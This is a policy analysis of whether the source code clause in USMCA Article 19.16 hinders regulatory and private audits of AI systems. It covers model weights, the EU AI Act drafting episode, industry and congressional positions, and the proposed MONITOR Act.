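The WTO talks that the United States stepped back from produced an agreement without a source code clause. Sixty-seven members have joined the agreement, which ITIF calls much weaker than the USMCA's digital chapter. US support might not have changed this, since members were still far apart on the difficult provisions in 2023. But the USMCA is now one of the main agreements in which the United States has a binding source code clause, and its future is uncertain.

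The United States declined to renew the USMCA at the joint review on July 1, 2026. The USTR statement, reprinted in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), cites the agreement's shortcomings and US trade deficits with both partners. The agreement now runs until 2036, with annual reviews, unless the three governments agree to extend it. Any of them can leave with six months' notice.

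Later that month, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he hoped to reach interim deals by the end of the year (Forbes México, *Jefe de Comercio de EU busca alcanzar acuerdos provisionales sobre el T-MEC*, 2026). Canada then suspended negotiations in August and imposed counter-tariffs in September. By November the United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). In early December Greer said that all three countries might still reach an interim agreement at the coming G20 summit, although technical work could remain afterwards (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

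Source code has not been prominent in these talks. The confirmed agenda for the July round between the United States and Mexico included electronic payment services but not Article 19.16. As of October, ICPA had found no formal proposal from any of the three governments to change how the article applies to AI. For the 2027 review, USTR is taking public comments until January 12 on any aspect of how the agreement works.

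## Whether the clause obstructs audits of AI systems

An AI audit checks whether a system is safe, lawful or fair. The regulator exception in Article 19.16 lets officials read source code for a specific inquiry. But some AI laws and proposals require routine checks before a system goes on sale, and private auditors may carry them out. Critics say the clause obstructs these checks, and they are right about some audits, mainly those in which every seller has to disclose its code in advance or someone other than a regulator reads it.

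### The case against the clause

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, set out the legal argument in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022). Irion reads the exceptions in source code clauses, including the USMCA's, as covering only requests that regulators and courts make case by case, once a product is in use. They would not cover a law that required a code review of every system before sale or let academics or journalists examine the code. The government would then have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, where it bears the burden of proof. Irion thinks this is risky because countries have not yet agreed on how to govern algorithms, so a government has no accepted standard to cite in its defense.

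Rethink Trade, a programme of the US anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, made a more political version of the argument in its 2023 report *Undermining AI Regulation in the U.S. and Abroad*. According to the group's 2023 press release *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations*, industry wanted binding trade rules that would bar governments from requiring advance reviews of AI systems.

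In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a University of Oxford policy brief, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn that if nobody can inspect the code before a product goes on sale, a breach may come to light only after the product has harmed someone. They would prefer trade agreements to drop source code clauses and strengthen trade secret rules instead. New Zealand stopped negotiating such clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* raises the audit objection to the clause in the EU's recent agreement with India.

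The text of Article 19.16 supports only part of Irion's reading. The word "specific" suggests one case at a time, but the exception does not require the product to be on sale, and an "inspection" or "examination" can happen before then. The limit on who may receive the code is much clearer, since the exception mentions only regulatory bodies and courts.

### Four audits of a hiring program

Suppose a US company sells Canadian employers a program that ranks job applicants. A Canadian regulator could start with a black-box audit, submitting thousands of invented applications in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the rankings. Article 19.16 permits this because the regulator doesn't need access to the code.

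Irion, however, concludes that the clause also stops governments from requiring access to APIs, because APIs are written in source code. This matters for audits because large-scale testing often goes through an API. Jones and colleagues think Irion's reading is reasonable enough that future agreements should rule it out. It seems a stretch for ordinary testing, since a person who sends queries through an API does not see the code behind it. The worry would be more serious if a law required the company to hand over the API's own code.

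If a rejected applicant complains and the paired applications reveal a gap between men and women, the regulator exception clearly allows the regulator to order a white-box audit and demand the code that produces the rankings. Reading code can reveal the cause of a problem that outside tests have only detected. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, tests showed that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and Irion notes that US academics later found the section of code responsible. The treaty does not mention outside specialists hired to read the code, but the regulator can probably use them, because the article requires safeguards only against "unauthorized" disclosure.

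A conformity assessment that every hiring program must pass before sale is harder to judge. If the assessor works from test results and general documentation, the government can require the assessment without demanding any code. If the law makes each seller disclose its source code, access becomes a condition of sale, which the article bars. A public agency could reply that each review is a specific examination. A private certification company would find that argument harder to make, because the exception does not mention private assessors.

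The UK and Ukraine closed much of this gap in their digital trade agreement. Their exception names "designated conformity assessment" bodies alongside regulators and courts, and leaves out the word "specific". Jones and colleagues still object that the agreement does not define these bodies, so private auditors cannot be sure it includes them. Canada could also defend its law under Chapter 32 of the USMCA as necessary to enforce its discrimination laws. Irion thinks a law limited to high-risk systems would have a better chance than a broader one under general exceptions of this kind.

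An earlier study by Irion discusses a more demanding proposal from Germany's Data Ethics Commission for "always-on" oversight of potentially very harmful systems through a live interface. The USMCA would probably allow this if the interface carried only inputs and outputs, but giving officials permanent access to the code would hardly count as a specific examination.

A university researcher who wants to read the hiring program's code is in the weakest position. The company may share the code voluntarily, but Canada would breach the article if it allowed the program on the market only after the company opened its code to approved researchers, and the regulator exception would not help. Canada might avoid a breach by fining companies that refuse access instead of keeping their programs off the market. It could also require companies to give researchers data instead of code, as the EU's Digital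 Services Act does for very large online platforms. Irion argues that even this conflicts with a source code clause when the data comes through an API, but that argument depends on the same broad reading of what counts as access to code.

### Whether the clause covers model weights

In many AI systems, the source code matters less than the model weights. The code that runs a large language model mostly describes arithmetic, while the weights, which are billions of learned numbers, determine its answers.

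A much simpler version of the hiring program shows why lawyers could disagree about whether Article 19.16 covers weights. Suppose the program calculates each applicant's score as

score = 0.6 × experience + 0.4 × test result.

If a programmer typed the weights 0.6 and 0.4 into the program, they are part of its source code and the article protects them. If the program learned them from past hiring decisions, they are probably stored in a separate data file, and the code contains only an instruction to multiply each input by its weight and add the results.

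On an ordinary reading, the numbers in that file are not source code, because nobody wrote them as instructions. They also do not fit the treaty's definition of an algorithm very well, since it requires a sequence of steps. Even then, the article protects an algorithm only when it is "expressed in" source code. A company could reply that the steps are incomplete without the numbers. Jones and colleagues think "source code" could reasonably include algorithms and even training data, because computer scientists have no settled definition of the term. The narrower reading seems closer to the text, but no dispute panel has decided the question.

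If the narrower reading is right, Canada could, without breaching the article, require a US developer to hand over its weights before sale. That would remove one obstacle to white-box audits, although auditors usually also need some code to run the model. The narrower reading would also leave many AI companies' most valuable asset unprotected.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has asked USTR to add this protection. Its filing for the USMCA review (CCIA, 2025) proposed an annex in which the three governments would promise not to require "disclosure of AI model weights as a condition for marketing" an AI application. The request suggests that CCIA does not think the present text clearly protects weights. The annex would also commit each government to accept conformity assessments done in the other two countries, so CCIA is not asking for an end to checks before sale.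 The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Comments on the USMCA Joint Review* (2025) and the Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* urged USTR to keep the existing rules on source code.

The consumer group Public Citizen criticised these filings in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025). It argues that auditors may need information about weights to find security flaws, discrimination or dangerous behaviour. It also says CCIA wants to bar governments from "requesting information" on weights as a condition of market access. CCIA's wording is narrower and covers only compulsory disclosure of the weights themselves. Under that wording, a regulator could still ask how a developer had tested its model, or demand the weights in an investigation after the model was on sale.

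### How a trade agreement changed the draft EU AI Act

The only documented case of a source code clause affecting an AI law is in the EU. In June 2022 Irion asked the European Commission's trade department for papers on digital trade that mentioned source code, algorithms or AI. The request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), was partly successful. The news outlet Euractiv later published *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, which reported on internal papers that Irion had obtained from the Commission.

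*Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reproduces the main passages of the Euractiv report. On April 9, 2021, less than two weeks before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, its trade department asked its digital policy department to bring the draft into line with the EU-UK agreement. The draft gave "full" access to source code to market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, and to notified bodies, the independent auditors that certify some products before sale. The trade department asked its colleagues to delete the word "full", to let notified bodies see code only to assess a high-risk system, and to have both groups keep the code confidential. The Commission made all the changes.

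Jones and colleagues say the EU had to reduce its regulatory ambitions, but the practical effect was probably modest. Both groups kept their access to source code, and auditors lose little if a rule limits them to the code needed for the audit.

The episode still weakens one of Cory's arguments. He and Sacks cited the AI Act as evidence that the EU-UK clause had not stopped the EU from legislating on source code, but the papers show that the clause had shaped the proposal before legislators received it. Such an effect never appears in a trade dispute, because officials remove the conflict before there is a law to challenge.

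The trade department's influence on the later stages is less clear. A non-governmental organisation asked for the department's correspondence on the Act since April 2021, and the Commission withheld some of it to protect its position in trade talks. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*, the Commission released more in September 2024 but still withheld some passages.

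The final Act gives narrower access than the 2021 proposal did. Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities see source code only as a last resort. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, also only as a last resort, whereas the proposal had given them access to source code. Legislators may have made these changes for reasons unrelated to trade. The Act also lets most providers of high-risk systems, including those of hiring software, do their own conformity assessments, so they do not have to show their code to an outside assessor before sale.

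The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to these models, including their source code, to evaluate them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported in March that draft procedural rules would extend this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. Each decision requesting access would have to specify the components and conditions, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Such a request would come from a regulator and concern one model, so it would fit easily within the USMCA's regulator exception.

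### How supporters reply

Cory does not appear to have published a detailed answer to the audit objection, so these replies come from other supporters.

In *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, Barfield (2024) argues that the USMCA's exceptions are sufficient. Barfield says an exception for "legitimate" public policy gives governments full authority to step in if trade rules conflict with AI policy. But that exception belongs to the article on data transfers, and Article 19.16 has no equivalent. Barfield also says that nobody in the debates on AI policy had raised an alarm about the USMCA or similar agreements, but Irion and Rethink Trade had done so by then.

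CCIA claims more narrowly that there is "no credible evidence" that the rules would constrain reasonable changes to US law. This is plausible, partly because Article 19.16 does not protect US companies from their own government. But the claim has little bearing on how the rules affect other countries' laws, and the European evidence comes from those countries.

A stronger argument for supporters is that much auditing needs no code. Irion accepts that some types of audit do not require it, and expected assessors under the EU proposal to rely mainly on documents. Testing a trained hiring model with a few thousand paired applications could show directly whether it favours men, while reading its code may reveal little about this.

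Jones and colleagues answer that more access lets auditors assess a system more thoroughly. They say outside auditors typically settle for black-box tests because developers are wary of allowing more, and that a poor audit can give the public false confidence in a system. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much disclosure an effective audit of the largest models requires. This uncertainty is a reason to be as cautious about a treaty that rules out a broad duty to disclose code for years as about the duty itself.

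In a joint letter to Greer, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups also warned that forced disclosure can expose US companies to cyberattacks and theft of their intellectual property. This is a good argument against requiring every seller to file its code with the government, because an archive of that code would attract hackers. It is a much weaker argument against an audit in which officials read the code on the company's own computers.

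### The dispute in Congress

In November 2025, 17 House Democrats asked Greer to remove Article 19.16. They wrote that external audits of AI systems "generally require source code disclosure" (Members of Congress, 2025), a stronger claim than Irion makes. They also said the article would preempt US laws. However, the act that implemented the USMCA gives US law priority over the agreement if they conflict. Canada or Mexico could bring a trade complaint against a US audit law on behalf of their companies, but the law would remain in force.

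At the January 2026 hearing where Cory testified, Dan Mauer of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, called it alarming that trade agreements give large companies "robust protections" for the source code of their algorithms but lack meaningful protections for workers (Mauer, 2026, *Testimony of Dan Mauer*). Mauer did not discuss audits directly, but he described gig workers who cannot find out how algorithms assign their tasks and set their pay. A union that wanted to examine such an algorithm would face the same obstacle as the university researcher, because it is not a regulator or a court.

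On July 22, 2026, three weeks after the United States declined to extend the USMCA, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky urged Greer to remove the source code provisions from any revised agreement. They also objected to the proposal on model weights and asked whether officials had discussed the secrecy of algorithms with technology companies. They wrote that the USMCA prevents governments from requiring source code outside open investigations, overlooking the inspections and examinations the exception also allows. But they have a good case that the article makes it harder to regulate companies before a problem arises.

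### Applying the clause to the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Congress has not passed the bill.

Article 19.16 would not limit what the regulator could demand from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for models they own in the United States. It could matter for a Canadian developer whose model needed approval before release, because approval would then be a condition of entering the market. There would be no conflict if the regulator tested the model only by sending it queries. If the regulator demanded the weights, that would probably also be lawful under the present text, but it would breach CCIA's proposed annex unless an exception applied.

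If the regulator demanded the developer's training code, the United States could argue that evaluating one named model is a specific examination. This argument is stronger than it would be for hiring software, because a regulator would probably review a few advanced models individually. However, the requirement would still apply to every such model. The United States could also invoke the security exception, which would be plausible if the model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

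The clause would matter more if Canada passed the same law. Many of the developers seeking approval there would be American, so Article 19.16 would protect their code and the US government could bring a complaint on their behalf. Canada could reduce the risk of a complaint by first testing each model through queries and asking for code only when it needed to explain a particular result.
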